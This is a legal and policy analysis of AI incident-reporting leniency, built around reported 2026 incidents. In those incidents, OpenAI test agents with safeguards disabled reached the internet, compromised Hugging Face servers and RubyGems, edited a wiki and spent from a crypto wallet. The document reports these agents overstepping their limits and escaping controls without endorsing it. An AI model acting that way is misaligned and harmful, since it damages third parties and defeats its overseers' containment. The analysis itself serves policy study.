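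There was no sign in early November of a general retreat from enforcement. Bonk (2026), in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, reported on November 6 that the Justice Department had set up a separate, confusingly named unit to keep "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating AI. But the unit pursues people who misuse AI, so its creation is weak evidence of how the government will treat a developer whose own agent escapes.

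For developers, "reversal" is probably too strong a word. The task force softened its tone and offered a new incentive, but no account describes it withdrawing the demand to report. The FTC's handling of Anthropic would be better evidence than either statement. If the agency is more lenient about incidents that Anthropic found and reported itself than about those that outsiders uncovered first, the demand and the leniency are working as one policy. If it drops its questions about safeguards, 金融界 will have been right about a reversal.

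## Developer liability after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

If the November recommendation covers developers, it would most obviously help OpenAI. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, where programmers share AI models and data, is a good test of that interpretation because OpenAI has documented the attack in detail and several different laws might apply.

### What happened and when OpenAI knew

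In early July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. Agents in these tests reached the internet without permission and went looking for the answers on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, as OpenAI set out in a technical report in August. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the report, the company wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". The two documents give these dates:

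| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| June 27 | After a security alert, on-call staff trace suspicious activity to a hacking test and advise that it need not stop |
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal server, and shut it down |
| July 7 | The tests resume |
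| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion itself, announces it |
| July 19 | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it ended, but had seen agents misbehaving in its own network since late May. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew particular attention to the June 27 decision.

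Leniency could hardly have sped up the July disclosure, which took two days. A report in late June would have been more useful, though it could not have identified Hugging Face as the next target. OpenAI later discovered that agents had used exposed Hugging Face access tokens in May. If it had noticed then and told Hugging Face, Hugging Face might have looked for other exposed credentials before the agents found 14 of them on July 10. But OpenAI's staff didn't think the problem in June was serious enough to stop a test, so fear of a federal penalty probably wasn't what kept the company from reporting it.

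### The record of late disclosures

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in much faster than most of its other incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 incidents on the company's public list in mid-October. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

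Outsiders were the first to disclose several incidents. On May 11, OpenAI's agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a public library of code. OpenAI confirmed this only after researchers published their evidence on September 11 (Reuters, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, 2026). The researchers reported that OpenAI had never told RubyGems. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) saw two possible explanations for this, both bad: OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs, or it knew about the attack and didn't disclose it.

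*Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes more undisclosed attacks that researchers found later in September, including some on Australian government sites. On June 18 an agent had opened non-public files in Australia's Medicare statistics service. The Australian government complained that OpenAI took about three months to notify it, according to *OpenAI's AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026), which summarizes a New York Times story.

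Leniency can only speed up reports of incidents that a developer already knows about. In mid-October, OpenAI added four cases from June to its list, three of which it had not discovered until August or September. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it without permission. OpenAI might have reported that case sooner if it had searched its logs more quickly, but a regulator's promise of leniency would not have helped.

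The best-documented case of nondisclosure involves a German coding wiki, where agents made more than 15,000 edits starting in mid-May. The edits stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI viewed the site, which researchers took as a sign that employees knew about them, according to Fortune (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reported that OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the episode because it resembled others it had already shared. The company was also under pressure over Hugging Face at the time. Embarrassment seems a more likely motive than fear of a regulator, though a company would be unlikely to admit to that fear.

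### Criminal hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly or intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that they must also be ready to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. A person who logs in with a stolen password easily meets this test. But nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, and nobody there seems to have known about the break-in while it was happening.

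Some commentators think the case is strong anyway. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" would make the published reports read like an indictment. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* argued that OpenAI's announcement seemed to contain every element of the crime.

But replacing the agent with an employee adds the intent that is missing from the actual case. A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on its behalf, because courts attribute the employee's intent to the company. No court has attributed an AI agent's "intent" to a company. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* objects that doing so would more or less make the agent a legal person.

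*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, pointed to a provision on people who intentionally access a computer without authorization and recklessly cause damage. It suggested that running a hacking test with safeguards disabled and some connection to the outside world could be reckless. But a developer's recklessness would not be enough for liability under this provision, because the access must still be intentional.

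Their precedents also involve code deliberately sent to other people's machines, whereas OpenAI was trying to contain its agents. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university and military computers without further direction from him. In 2021 a court found that a car owner had adequately alleged intent against Porsche over a software update that caused unintended damage.

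A ruling in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity might help prosecutors a little. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), the court held that when an AI tool helps a user navigate a website, the user is the one accessing the site. A prosecutor could argue by analogy that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face because it ran the agents, but this wouldn't show that OpenAI did so intentionally.

Each incident weakens the defense of ignorance. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could claim it didn't know its agents were capable of this. By October, OpenAI had listed 19 incidents. But a company that knows some tests end in a break-in still doesn't know that the next one will. Ryan Calo, a co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, set a high bar, saying a company would have to be substantially certain that the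 crime would occur and go ahead anyway, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026). Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the Act as it stands.

Leniency would therefore change little, because by following the task force's advice the Justice Department would be giving up a case it would probably lose. The department's policy is already generally not to prosecute companies that promptly report their own crimes, cooperate and repair the damage. The June executive order directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to hack illegally, but an executive order can't remove the intent requirement from a statute.

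*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that prosecutors had filed no charges as of October 13, but that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to those who run AI agents. If the bill passed, a promise of leniency from prosecutors would be much more valuable to developers.

### Negligence suits by the victim

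The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets victims sue, but they have to prove a violation, which raises the same problem with intent. A negligence claim doesn't require intent. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that this failure caused Hugging Face a loss. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the situation to that of a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked and is responsible for what the tiger does, even without wanting it to hurt anyone.

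Hugging Face would have decent evidence that the harm was foreseeable, because OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over one of its servers. OpenAI could answer that the takeover happened inside its own network and that it knew of no earlier case like Hugging Face. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident". A developer whose agents break out next year will find it harder to make that claim, because repeated incidents make later ones easier to foresee, according to legal experts quoted in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

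The special test conditions don't help OpenAI much either. *For the General Counsel*, a note by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, stressed that the summer's incidents occurred in evaluations with reduced safeguards or permissive conditions, not in ordinary commercial use. That may reassure a developer's customers, but the victim in a negligence case would reply that the developer chose those conditions.

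If Hugging Face sued for negligence, a court might hold it responsible for part of the loss, because the agents used credentials that its users had left exposed online and flaws in its own software. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as staff time spent on an investigation, when nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. Lawyers could dispute whether a compromised server counts as damaged property.

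Hugging Face has chosen not to sue, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. OpenAI had helped it investigate and given it access to models for cyber defense. Hugging Face may therefore have thought cooperation was worth more than damages, but other victims might sue.

Leniency would not directly change the outcome of a negligence suit, because agencies can't waive a victim's claim. It could still affect the suit indirectly if, for example, the FTC closed its investigation early and victims lost findings they could have used in court.

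### State reporting laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It does not take effect until January 1, 2027, so it could not have applied in July.

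State laws in California, New York and Illinois probably would not have covered the Hugging Face incident. According to Newsroom America, those laws apply to incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or that involve deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. California's law also applies when a loss of control over a model causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion.

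California's provision on deception fits the incident most closely. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior. OpenAI's agents did get around its controls, and the company called the incident a "warning shot", but a model can break through a control without deceiving anyone. MIT Technology Review concluded that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose. Even if it had one, it could easily have met the 15-day deadline, since it went public two days after the July 19 alert.

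These laws therefore miss most of what happened in 2026. Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, identified serious incidents that pose no imminent catastrophic risk as a new problem for lawmakers. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, has a broader definition that includes a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. That wording would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but also every attack in which a criminal gets a chatbot's help, so developers might have to file a huge number of reports.

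Federal leniency would not change a developer's liability under these laws, because the states enforce them. California allows its emergency office to accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's if the federal one is at least as strict. The standards Emil Michael is drafting might eventually qualify. But a developer that chose the federal standard and then broke it would still be violating California law.

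### Whether agencies should be lenient with developers

The FTC investigation is the main legal risk OpenAI faced after July that federal leniency could reduce. The argument for leniency is that earlier reports would warn other potential victims. Something similar happened in July, when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own test records and discover that its models had entered the systems of three organizations, as Cohen and colleagues described. Two of the three had not noticed. State reports are a poor substitute for such warnings because California will publish only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025).

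But OpenAI made that disclosure without any promise of leniency. Many of its later disclosures were slow because it hadn't found the incidents, and leniency would not have fixed that. Voluntary reports also contain only what the developer chooses to include. For example, OpenAI let outside researchers examine the Hugging Face break-in, but it set the terms, and their review covered only about a week, according to Fortune. A legal duty to search logs and report incidents would address these problems better, and OpenAI has asked Congress for clear incident-reporting rules. Until Congress creates such a duty, leniency might still bring in some reports that cautious lawyers would otherwise hold back.

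The argument against leniency is that it lets the company that caused the harm avoid paying for it. Hugging Face had to contain and reconstruct an unprovoked attack, and Australia had to open a forensic investigation. If a developer can save money on containing its agents and then avoid a penalty by reporting the resulting incident, it has less reason to run its tests safely. The developer also has more control over that risk than anyone its agents might attack.

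Defenders of leniency can reply that it would remove only the government's penalty. The victim could still sue, and the agency could require the developer to pay for repairs before granting any relief. The right to sue works reasonably well for a victim with lawyers and a large, provable loss, but the German wiki's volunteers are unlikely to take OpenAI to court over 15,000 unwanted edits. The repair condition would matter much more to them.

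An agency could get most of the benefit with fewer drawbacks by separating the report from the conduct that led to the incident. It could promise not to punish a developer for minor or unforeseen failures revealed in a prompt report, while still pursuing one that restarted a dangerous test after clear warnings. OpenAI's decision to resume testing on July 7 would be a hard case under such a rule because its staff had seen the warnings but had not yet understood them, though a developer that did the same now would have a much weaker excuse.

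## Two laws that already protect companies that report

Two federal laws already give some protection to companies that report cyber threats or incidents. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) protects companies that choose to share information about threats. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require many operators to report serious incidents and limits what the government can do with those reports. Neither law excuses the weak security that let an attacker in, so the November recommendation could add the most there.

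### What companies may share under the 2015 Act

The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, allows any company to share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with other companies or the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose, even if another law would forbid it. A defensive measure might be a filter that blocks an attacker's traffic. The definition of an indicator, reproduced in Pillsbury's *Cyber Threat Indicator*, covers information needed to describe or identify such things as an attacker's probing of a network, a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control or the harm an incident caused. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

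The definition covers methods and weaknesses no matter who the attacker is, so it should include most attacks by AI agents. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, thinks the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he still wants Congress to add terms such as distillation attacks, which copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

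An incident report often contains more than indicators. Suppose an agent gets into a power company's network through a forgotten remote login. The login, the flaw in its software and the agent's commands are indicators. An old memo in which an engineer warned managers about the login probably isn't one, because nobody needs it to identify the threat, but it could be the most damaging document in a regulator's case.

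### Lawsuits, regulators and public disclosure

Courts must promptly dismiss a suit against a company for monitoring its own systems or sharing indicators if the company followed the Act. As Constantin explained, this protection shields defensive monitoring from wiretap and surveillance rules. It does not cover claims over the attack itself. If thieves take customer records from a bank and the bank shares the thieves' methods, customers can still sue the bank over the theft, but not over the sharing.

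A company that shares with the federal government generally has to use a Department of Homeland Security channel to get this protection. That channel is run by CISA, which has no seat on the task force. As an exception, regulated companies may discuss a threat directly with their own federal regulator.

According to the U.S. Code, the Act also lets agencies use shared information only for listed purposes, such as cybersecurity, responding to specific threats of serious harm and prosecuting certain crimes. Federal, state and local agencies may not use it to regulate a company's "lawful activities", including through enforcement, although they may draw on it when writing new cybersecurity rules.

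The word "lawful" weakens this protection where companies most need it. If the power company broke a security rule by leaving the login open, its regulator could argue that the ban on enforcement doesn't apply. The company could reply that imposing a fine isn't on the list of permitted uses. That argument is decent but untested, so a cautious lawyer would not want to rely on it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says more simply that the Act prevents shared information from being used against companies in regulatory proceedings. Even on that reading, the regulator could inspect the company, find the open login itself and impose a fine.

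A developer that shared details of a break-in by its own agent could also be giving prosecutors evidence, because the crimes on the list include violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Intent is hard to prove, so this risk is small for now, but it would grow if Congress extended that law to companies that run AI agents.

Shared indicators are also exempt from federal and state public records laws, and a company that shares them keeps its legal privileges and trade secret protection. Competitors may exchange indicators and help each other respond to threats without violating antitrust law. For example, three rival banks could share information about an agent that had attacked all of them, but this protection wouldn't cover discussions of the fees they charge customers.

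The Act creates no duty to share information or warn anyone, according to the U.S. Code. It was in force throughout the summer of 2026, when OpenAI could have used it to tell other companies how its agents were reaching the internet. Legal protection for sharing therefore doesn't ensure that a company will give an early warning.

### Two lapses and a third deadline

Congress originally authorized the Act for ten years. Since September 2025 it has survived on short extensions:

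| Period | Status of the 2015 Act |
|---|---|
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force under a first extension |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force under a second extension |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding law |

Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports the dates of the lapses from CISA's guidance. The law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) says the February extension applied retroactively from September 30, 2025. A bank that shared indicators during the first lapse therefore got its protection back months later, but it could not have counted on that when deciding whether to share.

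A ten-year renewal has support in both parties, and the White House wanted one in 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Paul wants any long-term renewal to ban federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. The Act is often called CISA 2015, and Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing it with the agency CISA, whose past work on online content angered Paul.

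Supporters have tried to get around the committee by using the annual defense bill. In early November, 35 industry groups, including banks and utilities, urged the bill's negotiators to keep a House provision that would extend the Act through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). As of November 23, Congress had not renewed the Act beyond December 11, so the Act faced a third lapse.

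The task force's recommendation could not replace the Act. If the Act lapsed, companies could still share information, but its protections would not apply to new activity. An agency could promise not to fine a bank for sharing, but it could not make a court dismiss a customer's wiretap claim or a competitor's antitrust suit.

### How much companies share under legal protection

The best data are on Automated Indicator Sharing, the government's system for passing indicators directly between computers. In a 2024 audit, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that participation had fallen to its lowest level since 2017. The number of indicators shared fell by more than 90 percent between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns.

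This was more a failure of the system than of the legal shield, because the agency that left did not need protection from lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service reported in May 2026 that the system still mainly carries indicators from government agencies. The numbers also exclude warnings that companies share directly or through industry groups, which the Act also protects. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that CISA had improved the quality and timeliness of data on its sharing platform and planned to make joining simpler.

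The lapses gave a rough test of whether legal protection matters. Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026 that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, but that the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organizations from starting. But CSC 2.0's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2026), which tracks the recommendations of a former congressional commission on cyber policy, concluded that weaker liability protections, along with lapsed contracts, had strained trust between government and industry.

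Both accounts can be right. Companies in Daniel's alliance had already set up their sharing arrangements and convinced their lawyers, so a short gap gave them little reason to stop. A water company considering sharing for the first time would have to pay for staff and legal advice without knowing whether the protection would last until spring. If both are right, a temporary policy such as the task force's 12 months of leniency would probably do more to keep companies reporting than to persuade new ones to start.

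In a report that GAO published on November 20, experts described uncertainty about liability as a major reason that companies hesitate to voluntarily share information about AI tools. Long-term liability protection was one of the report's 16 policy options, according to Bureaucracy Times. The report supports the worry about a chilling effect more directly than anything in the accounts of the task force's meeting, though expert opinion is weaker evidence than a count of reports that companies withheld.

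### What CIRCIA will require

CIRCIA became law in March 2022, but its reporting duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. Under the rule CISA proposed in 2024, organizations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors would have to report if they are too large to count as small businesses. Some organizations, including certain hospitals, communications providers and defense contractors, would have to report regardless of size. The rule would cover an estimated 316,000 organizations, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026).

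An organization would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. It would also have to keep records of the incident for two years.

These duties fall on the organization that suffers an incident. If an agent escapes from a developer and breaks into a bank, CIRCIA calls for the bank to report it. The developer might also have to report if the agent seriously damaged the developer's own systems, but it would have no general duty to report what its agent did elsewhere. CIRCIA therefore fits the version of the recommendation that favors operators much better than the one that favors developers.

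The reports are exempt from public records requests, and agencies generally may not bring an enforcement case using information they obtained solely from a report to CISA. The statute also keeps the report, and documents created only to prepare it, out of evidence in lawsuits. This partly addresses the fear that a candid report will help the other side in court. Customers could still obtain the bank's ordinary security logs, because the bank would have created those anyway.

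The ban on enforcement doesn't cover the underlying incident, as Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks told Poireault, so a regulator that learns of the break-in from a newspaper can investigate it. An agency can also use the report itself if it expressly lets companies satisfy its own reporting rule by filing with CISA. That exception creates a tradeoff for the task force, which wanted both less overlap and less punishment. The power company might save time by filing one form for two agencies but lose some protection from the second.

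If a company doesn't report, CISA can ask it for information, issue a subpoena if it doesn't answer, and refer it to the Justice Department if it ignores the subpoena. A court can then punish continued refusal as contempt. Federal contractors also risk losing government business. CIRCIA sets no automatic fine for a late report, but a company that waits for a subpoena loses the protection for what it hands over, and CISA can pass that information to regulators or prosecutors. This gives companies a clear reason to report on time, which the October warning to AI companies did not.

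None of this was in effect when the task force met. CISA missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule, then missed targets in May and September 2026. A shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security contributed to the delay, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, and it was still there on November 23.

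In the meantime, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Companies can report voluntarily, and a separate program can protect what they submit from public disclosure. Operators may still have to report to other agencies under their sectors' rules.

### What the recommendation would add

| | 2015 Act | CIRCIA | Recommendation |
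|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for covered organizations once the final rule takes effect | Mostly voluntary; protection for operators may also cover required reports |
| What it protects | The sharing of threat information | The report | The company, from some penalties for the incident |
| Whom it binds | Courts and federal, state and local agencies | Courts, agencies and covered organizations | Nobody, unless an agency adopts it |
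| How long it lasts | Until December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it | No expiration date | At least 12 months |

The second row shows the difference for the power company with the forgotten login. Under the 2015 Act, the company could tell other utilities about the login without being sued for the warning. Under CIRCIA, it could describe the break-in to CISA and keep that report out of most enforcement cases. Under either law, its regulator could still discover the login independently and fine the company for it. An agency that followed the recommendation would not impose that fine, however it learned of the problem, provided the company had reported in good faith.

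That is a substantial addition, but it has much less legal force. A state utility commission has to obey the limits in both laws but can ignore a federal task force. A company can also ask a court to enforce a statute, whereas an agency that has only announced a lenient policy can usually reverse it.

CIRCIA could also reduce the number of incidents the recommendation covers. If CIRCIA's final rule takes effect during the 12 months, operators will have to report many serious incidents that they can now keep from CISA, and leniency limited to voluntary reports would no longer cover them.

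### The dispute over duplicated reporting

Companies fear penalties, but they also object to redundant rules. The infrastructure representatives who complained to GAO about these rules spoke on a panel in July 2026, with two each from energy, finance and health. *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reports that finance participants described one incident that could require a report within 72 hours to the credit union regulator, within 24 to 72 hours under CIRCIA's proposed rule, and within four business days under securities rules. Each rule defines a reportable incident differently.

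GAO counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies in a separate review that month, but many of them don't concern incident reporting, so the count overstates the duplication in reporting. Of the 19 that GAO assigned to energy, only two require incident reports, though energy companies also face rules written for other sectors. The panel is also limited evidence, because it had six members, all from organizations that had commented on earlier proposals. GAO used "a few" to mean one or two of those members.

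The paperwork from actual incidents seems modest for electricity companies, although they still have to spend time working out which rules apply. Under their industry's mandatory standard, they filed just 16 reports in four years, none of which described an incident serious enough to meet the standard's main threshold. They can already use an Energy Department form to satisfy that standard.

The administration has promised some relief. Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). CIRCIA also lets a company skip a report to CISA if it has given another agency substantially similar information within a similar timeframe and the two agencies have an agreement to share it.

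Two days before the task force met, the legal publication Lawfare published *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, in which Healey and Pearl (2026) argued that harmonizing cybersecurity rules had never been less important. They expect AI to remove much of the "harmonization tax", their term for the cost of complying with duplicative, conflicting or burdensome rules. They think most of the savings don't require the most advanced AI agents. They still want regulators to write rules that reduce risk and don't waste security teams' time.

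The argument is strongest for duplicated paperwork. An AI model could use a power company's account of a break-in to fill out several agencies' forms in minutes, and staff would only need to check the results. The argument is weaker when the rules conflict. If one agency wants details of a vulnerable control system and another rule requires the company to keep them confidential, the company still has to work out which rule to follow, however quickly the model drafts the report.

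AI also does little to reduce the fear of punishment. A company that uses it to file five reports still has five agencies reading them, and any of those agencies might open a case or notice that a report conflicts with what the company told the others. Easier paperwork therefore strengthens the case for focusing on penalties, because fear would account for more of the remaining reluctance to report.

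## What agencies could waive for a bank attacked by an AI agent

A bank is a good test of how much fear of punishment the recommendation could remove, because it answers to many regulators at once. This example uses an invented regional bank licensed by New York State. Its main federal regulator is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the bank's parent company, which is publicly traded.

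On April 5, 2027, a software maker releases a fix for a serious flaw in a program the bank uses to manage accounts. The bank's staff want to test the fix before installing it, so they schedule the installation for the end of the month. On April 21 an AI agent uses the flaw to copy the records of 300,000 customers, including their Social Security numbers. Staff discover this on Monday, April 26, and tell the bank's federal and state regulators the next day. They don't know who was running the agent.

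That last detail is realistic. In a November 17 letter to Clayton, the task force's chair, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds said that major US banks were finding unauthorized agents in customer accounts and sometimes couldn't tell whether the customer had sent them (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026).

### How an agency could grant relief

The FDIC could follow the recommendation most quickly by issuing a policy statement. It could announce that for 12 months it does not expect to fine banks for security failures that they report promptly and in good faith. Federal law exempts general policy statements from the public comment process for new rules, so the FDIC could publish one within days. In March 2020, the Department of Health and Human Services similarly promised that during the Covid emergency it would not penalize doctors who in good faith used ordinary video apps that might break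 health privacy rules. That policy lasted until 2023.

In a no-action letter, an agency's staff tell one company that they won't recommend enforcement over conduct it has described to them. This works well for planned conduct. For example, the bank could ask in advance whether it may give competitors certain details of an intrusion. But it can't ask about a break-in that hasn't happened, and if it is afraid to disclose a break-in, a letter afterwards doesn't help, because it would have to disclose everything to get one.

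An agency can also reduce the penalty at the end of a case. Under a joint policy from 1998, banking regulators already consider whether a bank cooperated or concealed a violation when they set a fine. But the bank doesn't learn how much cooperating will reduce its fine until after it has reported. The FDIC could fix that by publishing a discount, such as 75 percent off any fine for a bank that reports within 36 hours.

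Changing the rule itself is slower because the agency has to publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them, which could easily use up most of the 12 months. But a new rule binds the agency until it goes through the same process again. A rule change is also the proper way to remove a duty rather than just the penalty for neglecting it, though an agency can't remove a duty that comes from a statute. For a one-year experiment, a policy statement with a published discount seems the best fit.

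### What courts would allow

The legal basis for declining to enforce a rule is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners sentenced to death had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of certain drugs in lethal injections. The agency refused, and the Court held that judges should presume they can't review such a refusal. Its main reason was that no agency can pursue every violation, and an agency knows better than a judge whether a case is likely to succeed and worth the staff time. The Court added that an agency generally isn't coercing anyone when it declines to act, and that its choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict.

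Congress can limit the presumption by writing enforcement guidelines into a statute, and courts can then hold the agency to them. The Court also left open whether judges could review a general policy so extreme that it amounts to "an abdication of its statutory responsibilities". Justice William Brennan, in a concurring opinion, thought the ruling left room to review an agency's refusal to enforce a regulation that is still in effect.

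The FDIC would fall far short of abdication if it waived some fines for a year but still ordered banks to fix their systems. It would come much closer if it announced that banks could ignore the data-safeguard rules until 2028. Even then, a challenger would have to show that the policy caused it an injury that courts recognize. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states seeking more immigration arrests lacked standing, partly because people generally have no legal interest in the prosecution of someone else.

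An outsider is therefore unlikely to get the leniency struck down. The greater risk to the bank is that the agency's next leaders will withdraw the policy statement and seek a fine. The bank could argue that it relied on a published promise, and courts require fair notice before a penalty, but they rarely hold the government to informal assurances.

A bank would be much safer with a signed agreement that closed its own case than with an agency's bare promise not to fine banks. The Supreme Court did review the first Trump administration's attempt to end DACA, a program for immigrants who had arrived as children. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency’s Discretion* (2020), the Court did so because DACA gave people affirmative relief beyond a decision not to deport them. A bare promise not to fine banks gives them nothing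 comparable.

### Whether independent agencies must follow White House advice

Congress set up the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as independent agencies that work at some distance from the president. For decades their main legal protection was *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that let Congress bar the president from firing members of such commissions without cause.

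The Supreme Court overruled that precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, in March 2025 because her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities, and she sued. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that the president may remove FTC commissioners at will. The decision covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar bodies at will. The Court's reasoning clearly applies to the SEC, which writes binding rules and sues companies.

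A Federal Reserve governor is harder to fire than an FTC commissioner, though sources differ on what the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court upheld governors' protection from removal because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling, that the administration had not given the governor a chance to argue her case.

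None of these agencies has a legal duty to follow the task force's advice. *Slaughter* concerns who can be fired, but a February 2025 executive order gives the White House a more direct way to influence policy. The order requires independent agencies to submit draft regulations for review and consult the White House on their priorities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Reins in Independent Agencies* (2025). The order itself, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks.

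Trump might fire SEC commissioners who ignored the advice if he cared enough about it. Federal Reserve governors would also face pressure, but the threat behind it would be weaker. Presidential control also makes leniency less dependable, since a president could push an agency to be lenient in November and strict again in March.

### The bank's duties and who enforces them

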